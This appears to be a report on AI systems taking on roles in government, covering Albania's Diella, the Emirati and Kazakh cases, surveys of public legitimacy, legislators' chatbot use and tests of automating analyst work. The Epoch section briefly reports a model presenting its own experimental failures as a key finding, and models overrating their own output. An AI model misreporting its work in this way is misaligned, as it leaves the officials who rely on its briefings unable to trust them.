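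Some critics worry more about blame than bribery. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported fears in the region that political avatars would become scapegoats for unpopular decisions. The ruling makes that legally harder, because the decrees make Rama responsible for Diella and the Court confirmed that nothing had passed to the software. But politicians might still be able to shift blame, because voters who hear for years about "Minister Diella" may not know that the prime minister is responsible.

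Tirana's mayor, Erion Veliaj, has instead used AI to speak for him. He is in pre-trial detention on corruption charges, which he denies. *Tirana mayor Erion Veliaj uses AI avatar to address voters from jail* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he posted a video in which an AI avatar of him promised free school meals. Veliaj is clearly still the officeholder, and he is responsible for keeping the promise.

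### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the country's cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. He said it would support decisions, analyse them as they came up and give technical advice, but the announcement did not give it a vote.

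The Emirates also has a minister for artificial intelligence, Omar Al Olama, who is human and has held that brief since 2017. The country gave its AI system an adviser's role, whereas Albania gave software the title of minister.

Emirati voters don't choose their cabinet, so the usual democratic argument for human ministers, that the public must be able to remove them, has little force there. The government still didn't let the AI system make decisions. This one case can't show whether the rulers share the belief that a person should decide or simply don't want to give up power to a machine, because either motive would protect their posts.

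### Names on the ballot

AlgorithmWatch traces the idea of putting AI into elected office to 2017, when Evgeny Rodionov, a Russian YouTuber, organised a petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant from the technology company Yandex, on the ballot for the 2018 presidential election. AlgorithmWatch found no sign that he ever tried to submit the candidacy.

Two campaigns in 2024 got further by putting a human on the ballot. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor and promised to leave the decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, while he handled the parts of the job that had to be done in person. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person eligible to vote could be a candidate, but Miller met that requirement and could run himself. OpenAI shut down his chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and he lost in the August primary.

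In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion and received 179 votes. He ran as the human behind "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with residents around the clock. Volunteers were to score the policies that came out of those conversations, and Endacott promised to vote in the House of Commons according to their scores.

Endacott's plan left more to people than Miller's did, because residents would supply the ideas and judge them. Miller proposed to hold a public office and hand its decisions to a machine. Election law could stop VIC from standing, but not a human candidate from promising to obey it. If Miller had won, an eligible, elected mayor would have performed each official act, and the only kind of rule he would have been breaking is an authorship requirement. His defeat is weak evidence of whether voters would accept such an arrangement,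 because outsiders without a party usually lose.

### A vote on a Kazakh board

In each of these cases a human kept the binding power, even when the AI had a grand title or the human had promised to follow it. Kazakhstan may be an exception. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote. The fund holds the state's stakes in companies such as the national railway and the main oil and uranium producers. It said SKAI drew on the fund's internal documents and past board decisions.

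Unlike a title or a right to be heard, SKAI's vote could determine whether a state company gets an investment when the board is divided. The decision would then rest partly on a choice that no person had made, which would go further than anything in Albania or the Emirates.

The exception is probably smaller than it looks. SKAI is a director of a state-owned company, not a minister, and the government, as the fund's owner, can replace the board. SKAI will also usually vote with a human majority that would have prevailed without it. And its vote may not be legally valid. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies, as it stood when the fund made its announcement, allowed only natural persons to be directors. Unless the separate statute that governs the fund overrides that rule, SKAI's vote could, like Diella's ministry, exist in name only.

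An earlier case makes this more plausible. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, and headlines described it as the first AI director. The firm later explained that VITAL had observer status, and that the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis was favourable. That agreement gave the software something like a veto without making it a director.

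Samruk-Kazyna's directors could likewise follow SKAI's recommendations whether or not its vote is valid. A court could decide whether the vote has legal force only if a resolution passed only because of SKAI's vote and someone had a reason to challenge it.

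## Do citizens object to AI advice, or only to AI decisions?

People generally accept AI advice to politicians more readily than AI decisions, but many object to the advice as well. How much they object depends partly on what researchers ask them to judge. Political scientists divide legitimacy into three parts:

- **Input legitimacy** is about who has a say, meaning whether citizens can take part in a decision and influence it.
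- **Throughput legitimacy** is about the process that turns citizens' views into policy, and whether it is fair, open and accountable.
- **Output legitimacy** is about results, meaning whether policies achieve what they are supposed to.

An institution can produce good results while giving voters little influence over its decisions. Many people think independent central banks control inflation well, for instance, although nobody elects the bankers. The same could be true of AI if it made good decisions that voters had no way to influence.

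### An AI budget for the European Union

Starke and Lünich (2020) measured all three in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, an experiment with 572 members of a German online panel. In April 2019, each participant read a short text about the EU's annual budget, then worth €160 billion, and saw a pie chart of the spending. Everyone saw the same chart, but participants were given different accounts of who had decided on the spending.

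One group read about the existing procedure, in which the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate and amend it. A second group read that an AI system calculated the best distribution of the money, and politicians in the same institutions then debated its proposal and changed it if necessary. A third group read that the AI's budget took effect without political debate.

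Participants then rated the process on five-point scales. The input questions were about, for example, whether "people like me" could influence the decision, and the throughput questions were about whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, Starke and Lünich separately measured whether participants thought the process could achieve the budget's goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted the decision. The table compares both AI versions with the existing procedure.

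| Measure | AI decides | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.49 lower (r = 0.25) | 0.26 lower (r = 0.13) |
| Throughput | 0.35 lower (r = 0.15) | No significant difference |
| Output: achieving the goals | 0.22 lower (r = 0.11) | No significant difference |
| Output: accepting the decision | 0.35 lower (r = 0.15) | No significant difference |

The r values are standardised effect sizes. By convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so none of these effects is large.

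The AI deciding alone scored lowest on every measure, although its gap from the mixed version on achieving the goals could be due to chance. People rated the same budget lower when they read that an AI had chosen it, whereas Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher than the politicians on output.

AI advice did about as well as the existing system on process and results, but people felt they had less of a say. This score, called input legitimacy, was already only 1.9 out of 5 under the existing procedure. The further drop is a little surprising, because the AI mainly took over the first draft from the Commission, which voters don't elect either. Politicians could still change anything, yet participants rated the politicians' role at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.5 under the existing procedure. Perhaps participants assumed that whoever writes the first draft settles much of the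 result.

The third version was also less automated than its label suggests. In the text that participants read, the European Court of Auditors audited the AI's budget, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner signed it. A human signature therefore wasn't enough to make the AI's decision acceptable. But this version also removed the Parliament and the national governments, so people might have objected just as much to a budget that human accountants wrote and the president signed. The experiment didn't test that case.

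The participants were volunteers, 59% had been through higher education, and the experiment took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Two of the three groups had fewer than 200 people each, so the experiment could also have missed a small negative effect of AI advice on process or results.

### Helping MPs or replacing them

A more recent survey found much stronger objections to advice. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, collected in November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI in politics from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support): "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

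British respondents rated AI assistance 2.12 on average and AI decisions 1.40. Nearly four in five gave AI decisions the lowest possible rating, and almost half gave it to assistance, even though the question said that the decisions would be better. In Japan the averages were 2.48 and 2.21, so the distinction between advising and deciding mattered much less there. The mention of robots may have put some people off AI decisions.

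Some of the opposition to advice may come from a fear that people will stop thinking for themselves. In a survey by Nesta, a British innovation charity, the most common concern about AI in public services, chosen by 45% of UK adults, was that over-reliance on it would weaken human judgement and skill. Requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't fully answer this worry, because that person might simply approve the AI's advice.

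Support also depends on the service. Nesta found that 38% of people supported AI in healthcare and 31% opposed it, but more people opposed than supported its use in criminal justice. Pickering and colleagues also describe a 2023 British experiment by Horvath and others that varied the features of imaginary AI services. People were more supportive when a service was accurate, transparent and open to appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved.

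Trust and a sense of control can also move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment with British participants on tax, welfare and bail decisions. Hearing about AI's efficiency gains increased their trust in government but reduced their sense of control over its decisions.

### Would AI decide better than politicians?

In a poll of 2,500 European adults by Spain's IE University, 25% were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, as quoted by Starke and Lünich. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported the result as a quarter of Europeans preferring AI to politicians for policy decisions, but someone could favor letting an AI make important decisions and still want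 to keep the politicians.

The best-known recent figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI. The surveys ask whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In 2025, 37% agreed, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on more than 6,000 participants in 70 countries. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed.

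The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 58%, for a nearly identical question about local elected representatives. This is probably a mix-up, because 58% is also the share who said they trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to govern, and many may have had better experiences with chatbots.

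The ninth round also asked how people wanted to handle community decisions. Of the options offered, 49.7% preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. So at least nine in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives still didn't choose to let it decide. But only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so the answers show a wish for self-government more than a preference for human politicians.

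Another question in the same round is more relevant to Todd's argument for 80,000 Hours. Participants had to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This is the best evidence so far that many people object to AI lawmakers on principle, which the American research on off-limits jobs did not establish. Still, about a third of participants didn't rule out AI rule-making.

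These surveys don't represent the world's population. Participants in the ninth round came from an online research platform and were disproportionately urban, and two-thirds were under 35. Other surveys find that young people are less sceptical of government AI, so a more representative sample might have rejected AI lawmakers by a wider margin.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports what people in its member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, expect from government use of AI. About 43% were confident that AI would make services better suited to individual needs and 42% that it would cut costs, but only 35% expected fair treatment and 34% transparency. People therefore expected more from AI on results (output) than on process (throughput). They were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37%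 confident and 36% not. Many people who want a human to decide may doubt that their government will require it.

### Accepting a lost vote

Democracy depends on most of the people who lose a vote accepting the result. Political scientists call this losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it in an experiment with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers rigged the results so that every participant was told the group had decided against them each time.

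Before voting, about half the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw an interactive chart before they learned the result. The chart showed where an AI model predicted the interviewees stood on each proposal, based on their interviews, and viewers could listen to recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences.

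The chart greatly increased trust in the outcome (by 0.71 standard deviations) and understanding of the decision (by 0.77). Its effect on willingness to go along with the result was smaller and less certain (0.34). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. Among people who had done the interview, the chart increased trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had put more into the process and so took losing harder. One participant who had done the interview but not seen the chart said that when a vote went their way, "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it failed.

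In the German experiment, people felt they had less of a say when an AI wrote the budget, but they might feel they have more of one when an AI asks them what they think. Fulay and colleagues didn't compare AI with humans, though, so a human interviewer might have made people feel just as heard, and recordings selected by a person might have increased trust as much. The people who didn't see the chart got little more than the result, so almost any information about the other voters could have helped. Their experiment also can't show whether people would accept an AI's decision, because participants believed that a majority vote had settled each proposal.

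### How stable are these attitudes?

If people reject AI decisions because they believe humans should govern themselves, better AI won't change their minds quickly. If they reject them because AI is unfamiliar or because they distrust whoever runs it, their attitudes could shift within a few years.

There is good evidence that the objection is principled, including the two-thirds who ruled out AI rule-making even if it was more accurate. A 2023 study by König, which Pickering and colleagues summarise, found that people who value democracy for participation were more opposed to AI in political decisions, especially at higher levels of authority, while those who value it mainly for results were more open to it. In Britain, people with more trust in government were more supportive of AI that helps MPs, but trust had no significant link with support for AI that replaces them.

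The share of people who think AI could outperform their representatives also rose only slightly from round to round between March and August 2025, and was still around 37% in the ninth round, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. AI improved a great deal over this period, so the figure should have risen more if people's answers depended mostly on how capable AI is.

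People who are more familiar with AI do seem to view it more favourably, though. In the OECD survey, about three in ten people who said they could explain AI to someone else were very positive about government use of it, compared with about one in ten of those who didn't know the term. In a survey of 3,727 UK adults described by the Oxford Internet Institute, regular users of AI trusted it more and were more optimistic about it. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so neither result shows that using it changes anyone's mind. Scepticism was also common in Estonia, whose government is famous for its digital services.

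Both the OECD and the Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) study of AI in administration found that people who trust their government are *more* accepting of its use of AI. König found that people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics. These findings suggest that people don't turn to AI because they are fed up with their leaders, though the comparison between chatbots and representatives seems to suggest they do. The findings can be compatible, because someone can think a chatbot is wiser than their MP and still not trust the government to choose the chatbot.

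The objection to AI making laws looks fairly firm, while attitudes to AI advice look much more changeable. In the British survey, a statistical model explained 10% of the variation in attitudes to AI assistance, and 27% once it included people's general views of AI. For replacement by AI, the share rose only from 5% to 13%, partly because nearly everyone gave replacement a low score, which left less variation to explain.

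None of these surveys shows that the objection will last, however, because they didn't follow the same people over time. In the OECD survey, 41% of people aged 50 and over expected none of the listed benefits, compared with 24% of those under 30. If today's young people keep their views as they age, scepticism will decline, but they may become more cautious. The OECD warns that many people know little about AI and that their answers may not reflect informed, stable attitudes.

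### What people do

Insisting on a human decision might mean waiting longer or paying more tax, but survey respondents don't face those consequences. Even in a survey, convenience makes a difference. Only 3.7% in the ninth Global Dialogue wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, but 33% said they would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. The second question was about applying rules rather than making them, but it also offered people a faster process.

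People may also like AI's work more than the idea of AI doing it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model read group members' written opinions and drafted statements that as many members as possible could support. The members preferred these to statements written by humans. Many of the Britons who told pollsters they wanted no AI assistance for MPs might react the same way to a well-written amendment that AI had helped draft.

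Citizens also can't object to assistance they don't know about, such as ChatGPT's part in Rosário's ordinance in Porto Alegre. Albanians have had little chance to react to a real AI decision, since Diella has not yet run a tender.

Public opposition can nevertheless stop a government from using AI. Pickering and colleagues cite research showing that resistance to algorithms in criminal sentencing, welfare and policing has led to moratoria, outside audits and changes in regulation. Some of the worst failures have come from systems meant to help officials. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the OECD uses as an example, a government algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families. The scandal helped bring down the Dutch government, whose ministers resigned in 2021.

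## How much of the work of analysts and staff can AI take over?

MPs have never done all the work behind their decisions themselves; analysts, researchers and drafters do much of it. Many Britons told pollsters that they didn't want AI to help their MPs make decisions, but no legitimacy norm reserves these staff jobs for humans. How far AI can replace the staff depends on how well it does the work and on barriers unrelated to legitimacy, such as secrecy and employment law.

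### Politicians already use other people's words

Alexander Hamilton wrote most of George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796, working from an earlier draft by James Madison. Modern presidents openly employ speechwriters, and legislatures employ lawyers to draft bills. Voters hold the politician responsible for the words and rarely ask who wrote them.

Interest groups write bills too. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills written by companies and advocacy groups. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those had become law. These laws are as binding as any others, though the journalists presented the copying as a scandal.

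Some state lawmakers now defend using AI by comparing it to legislators' long-standing habit of borrowing text from other states or from lobbyists. Kent Roe, a Republican in South Dakota's House of Representatives who runs all his draft bills through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, makes this comparison in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026). "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas," he said.

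Roe is right that nobody requires legislators to write their own bills, but the comparison with model bills is weaker as a defence of AI drafts themselves. A model bill has an author who knew what the text was meant to do, and that author's lawyers have usually checked it. Journalists can also trace it to the group that wrote it by matching phrases, as the 2019 investigation did. A chatbot could reword a lobbyist's bill so thoroughly that phrase matching would fail.

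### Chatbots in the statehouse

South Dakota's 2026 legislative session gives some idea of which tasks AI has already taken over. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. When she was in law school, organisations paid her "handsomely" to do such surveys of all 50 states by hand. This time she used AI summaries to work out where to look, and a colleague amended his bill based on her findings.

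Another representative, John Hughes, used Grok with Roe's help to fit his proposal for a new class of taxable property into the state's existing tax rules. Hughes, a lawyer who doesn't specialise in property tax, told the committee he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning.

Roe checks Grok's answers by asking the same question ten times and trusting the answer if nine of the ten are similar. This would catch random errors, but a model that has learned something false may well repeat it every time. John McCullough, who runs South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative issue and got an answer citing a South Dakota law that didn't exist. When he objected, the next answer included an apology and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either.

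McCullough's council has to review every bill before it goes on the session's list, and several lawmakers told Hult they rely on this review and the later votes to catch errors. Liz Larson, a Democratic senator, was less confident. She said rigour had declined in the past year and that colleagues weren't even ashamed to say on the Senate floor that they had just looked something up.

Kansas legislators use chatbots to summarise bills before a hearing or vote, and *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (Irwin, 2026) found no rules for this. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic representative who prefers to read the testimony herself, pointed out that the legislature already employs staff to write summaries and find data. But the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February, and she thinks many colleagues use chatbots because they have no other choice. If so,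 some of what AI does is work that no human would have had time for, and counting its tasks would overstate how many people it replaces.

Most of these lawmakers use AI for research, summaries and talking points. But Altaf Uddin, the Kansas legislature's chief information technology officer, opposes using it to draft final legal text in the foreseeable future, because adding or dropping a single "not" can reverse what a bill means.

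### The office that writes bills for the House

The U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. It prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the office's 2025 budget testimony. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in that time. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled roughly three bills or amendments every two working days.

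The workload was rising before anyone blamed AI for it. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, requests rose by 72% from the same period two years earlier, and bills introduced rose by 39%. Burke mentioned AI only as something the office was trying to understand better.

By August 2026, congressional staffers and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, according to a Politico report by Owen Dahlkamp, summarised in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. A person who had advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spent more time fixing the AI drafts than they would have needed to write the bills from scratch.

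That is one anonymous adviser's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. A lawyer who starts from a short memo can ask what the member wants and then choose words that fit the existing law. If the staffer sends a finished-looking draft instead, the lawyer must also work out whether each odd phrase is deliberate, so the drafting office loses the time the staffer saved.

The office also has fewer experienced attorneys to fix chatbot drafts. It had 78 attorneys in 2025, and 58% of them had served for less than a decade, according to the March 2026 testimony that Stan cites. The year before, Burke had described a "training bottleneck" in which the experts who draft in an area of law also have to train the newcomers. Fixing a chatbot's drafts leaves those experts less time for both.

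One of the office's remedies for delays could let more AI text through unchecked. In 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" track, in which the office formats bills that clients have written themselves, without legal review. He introduced it to reduce delays and free lawyers for clients who want a review. But a staffer could use it to introduce a chatbot's bill that looks much like one written by the office's lawyers.

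Staffers are mostly using general chatbots, and better models with access to the House's drafting tools and legal files would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. For now, AI is making experienced drafters busier, even though drafting is one of the tasks it is supposed to take over.

### Analysts in Congress and Whitehall

Analysts at the Congressional Research Service write reports and confidential briefings for members of Congress. In March 2026 the Service's parent body, the Library of Congress, asked for an extra $5.4 million for a central AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for the Service. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) quotes the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, warning that without its own platform the Library "will be left behind, as will Congress".

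At the same hearing, Newlen said that the Service could not accept a single hallucination (an invented fact or source) or bad citation. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI, argued in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that no AI system can meet that standard, and that an expensive platform would sit unused if the Library insisted on that standard. She noted that the Service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had a backlog of thousands of unsummarized bills.

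Human analysts don't meet a zero-error standard either. The Arizona Senate's fact sheet on HB 2394, for example, gave the wrong number for a presidential order. It is fairer to compare the errors that remain in an AI system's work with those that remain in an analyst's, after the usual checks on both. The Service has reason to be stricter than most, though, because members of both parties rely on it to be neutral, and one invented source could give them a reason to stop relying on it.

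Elsewhere in Congress, access to AI is uneven. The House has been rolling out Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and began training staff to use it in February 2026, but Wilson reports that staff at every session she has taught felt behind and unsure of what they were allowed to do. Approval for a new tool can take more than a year. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. The small effect AI has had on Senate offices so far is therefore poor evidence of how much it could change their work.

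Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024. The users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate evaluation over the same months and also observed staff performing set tasks. Copilot users wrote summaries and emails faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

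Both British evaluations tested an office assistant built on 2024 models, so they provide little evidence about what current AI agents could do. The gap between their results still shows that people can feel faster with AI without getting more done, which is a reason to be careful with claims based on users' own reports.

### How task exposure is calculated

Task exposure is an estimate of AI's potential across whole occupations. Manning's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* describes the usual method: researchers take a list of the tasks in each job, often from the US government database O*NET, and experts judge from the descriptions whether AI would help with each one. Usually nobody tests an AI system on the tasks.

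Definitions of "help" vary. In a *Science* paper that Manning co-wrote, a task is exposed if AI could double the productivity of the worker doing it, which means halving the time it takes. One of that paper's measures gives a task 1 point if a chatbot could do this alone, half a point if it would need extra software built around the model, and nothing otherwise. The score for the occupation is the average:

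exposure = (tasks a chatbot speeds up + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) ÷ all tasks

The table applies this formula to a policy analyst and a legislator. The tasks are simplified from the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, and the points are only illustrative.

| Policy analyst's task | Points | Legislator's task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research social and economic trends | 1 | Look into matters that concern constituents | 1 |
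| Review existing laws for gaps | 1 | Prepare laws and amendments | 1 |
| Write briefings that compare options | 1 | Oversee government programmes | ½ |
| Estimate what a policy would cost | ½ | Negotiate with colleagues and interest groups | 0 |
| Consult officials and affected groups | 0 | Attend debates, votes and local events | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **0.7** | **Exposure** | **0.5** |

The analyst scores higher, but part of the gap depends on how the list divides the work. If debates, votes and local events counted as three separate tasks, the legislator's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.36 without any change in the job. A simple average also gives a task that takes most of the week the same weight as one that takes ten minutes. Exposure studies produce conflicting estimates, as Manning notes, so at least some must be far off.

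O*NET has no task data on legislators, so American studies that rely on it can't compare legislators' exposure to AI with that of other occupations. But legislators in South Dakota and Kansas already use chatbots to research issues, summarise bills and prepare speeches. These are some of the main things legislators do between votes, so a good part of their job is clearly exposed.

But a higher score would not make legislators easier to replace, because the US Constitution would still require members of Congress to be people even if AI could do everything in the right-hand column. Analysts have no such legal requirement protecting their jobs, and the need to consult affected groups will keep a person in the role only as long as AI does the consulting badly or the groups refuse to talk to a machine.

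Exposure scores also don't predict job losses, even for jobs that no norm protects. They leave out barriers to adoption, future progress in AI, how tasks within a job depend on one another, and demand. Manning gives the example of copy editors, who might earn more if AI let them finish more assignments, or less if the price of each one fell. Similarly, when anyone in a member's office can draft a bill in minutes, the office may ask for more bills, and the House may then need more lawyers to check them.

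### Could AI do an analyst's whole job?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this more directly by giving models the work of its own staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

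*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

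In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An analyst who made the same mistake in a briefing would give the minister a false claim and a confident explanation for it, and the minister could not easily notice the error.

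Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

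The models also rated their own output above better work by humans. A model that overrates its own briefings is a poor substitute for an editor, which is a problem for any office that hopes to save money by having AI check AI.

Still, these results probably understate how much of an analyst's week AI can already handle. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are dropped once AI masters them, the test will measure only the work AI still does badly. The best score also rose from 65% to 82% in a month, although differences between the two rounds may explain some of that increase.

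An employer could hire fewer people even if AI fails some tasks. If an analyst can correct an 82% draft in half the time it would take to write one, two analysts might do the work of four. But the House drafting office's experience suggests that correcting a draft can take longer than writing one. Whether AI saves time probably depends on how easy its mistakes are to spot. Epoch itself was still advertising research posts in October.

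### Choosing what to work on

Senior analysts carry out projects and also decide which ones are worth the time. The evidence on whether AI can make those decisions is mixed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only the preferences in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

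Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

The human advantage came partly from discussion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the two-point minimum raised it further. The models did not discuss the proposals with anyone. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. An official who asks one tired adviser for a quick opinion may therefore get nothing better than a model's opinion.

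Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this one. Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

AI does better on other tests, mostly those that cover methods rather than goals. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested the newest models in political economy, which is closer to government work, by comparing them with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to choose better questions.

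*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on the literature available in 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that the researchers pursued. Experts rated the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on their chances of success. The AI ideas that appeared in no human paper were rated lowest, which suggests that they were weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed.

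If this pattern carries over to policy work, senior advisers are better protected than junior ones. A committee researcher usually starts with a question someone else has chosen, so good methods may be enough. But a chief of staff has to decide which of forty issues the member should spend the month on. This comparison is uncertain, because political judgement also depends on what colleagues will vote for and what a minister privately wants, and none of these tests measured either.

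### What keeps people in these jobs

Staff have some protection even where AI could do their work, but it comes from rules and habits that serve other purposes.

**Secrecy.** Advisers handle material that they can't paste into a public chatbot, including members' private requests and unannounced drafts. This keeps AI from taking over their work only until their employer buys a secure system. The Library of Congress's proposed platform was meant partly, according to Wilson, to let the Congressional Research Service train models on confidential congressional data.

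Security clearance rules add a further check on classified work, because the government must approve each person who sees the material. These rules can also exclude human advisers. The American Governance Institute's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) includes a proposal to allow each House member one aide with a clearance for the most tightly controlled intelligence. A member without such an aide has much less help interpreting that material. The rules don't permanently exclude AI. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American national security agencies to use in classified environments. Approving one system for a whole agency could be easier than vetting hundreds of analysts, though a leak or fault in that system would affect everyone who used it.

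Someone still has to check drafts for errors such as a missing "not". McCullough describes his South Dakota council as the caretaker of the law, with a duty to keep the whole code consistent, and he doesn't expect AI to replace his trained staff. The need for checking protects the jobs of people who review drafts much more than the jobs of people who write them. AI may even increase the amount of checking for a while, because its text tends to look finished. If presentation is the strongest part of an AI proposal, as in *IdeaTaste*, a busy official can no longer treat clear prose as a sign of careful work.

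This protection depends on AI's error rate. Where a court can overturn a minister's decision because the briefing was incomplete, the minister has good reason to pay for human checks today. The minister would have the same reason to switch to AI if it left out fewer important facts than officials do.

**Labour rules.** New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act bars state agencies from using AI to displace employees or to cut their hours, pay or benefits. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, also preserves employees' rights under union contracts and makes agencies disclose some of their automated tools.

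The law protects analysts because losing a job harms them, and it would apply equally to someone who processes forms. It is not based on a public right to advice from a human. A protected employee can also let AI do most of the writing, so the job may survive while the human contribution to the briefing shrinks. A later legislature can also repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

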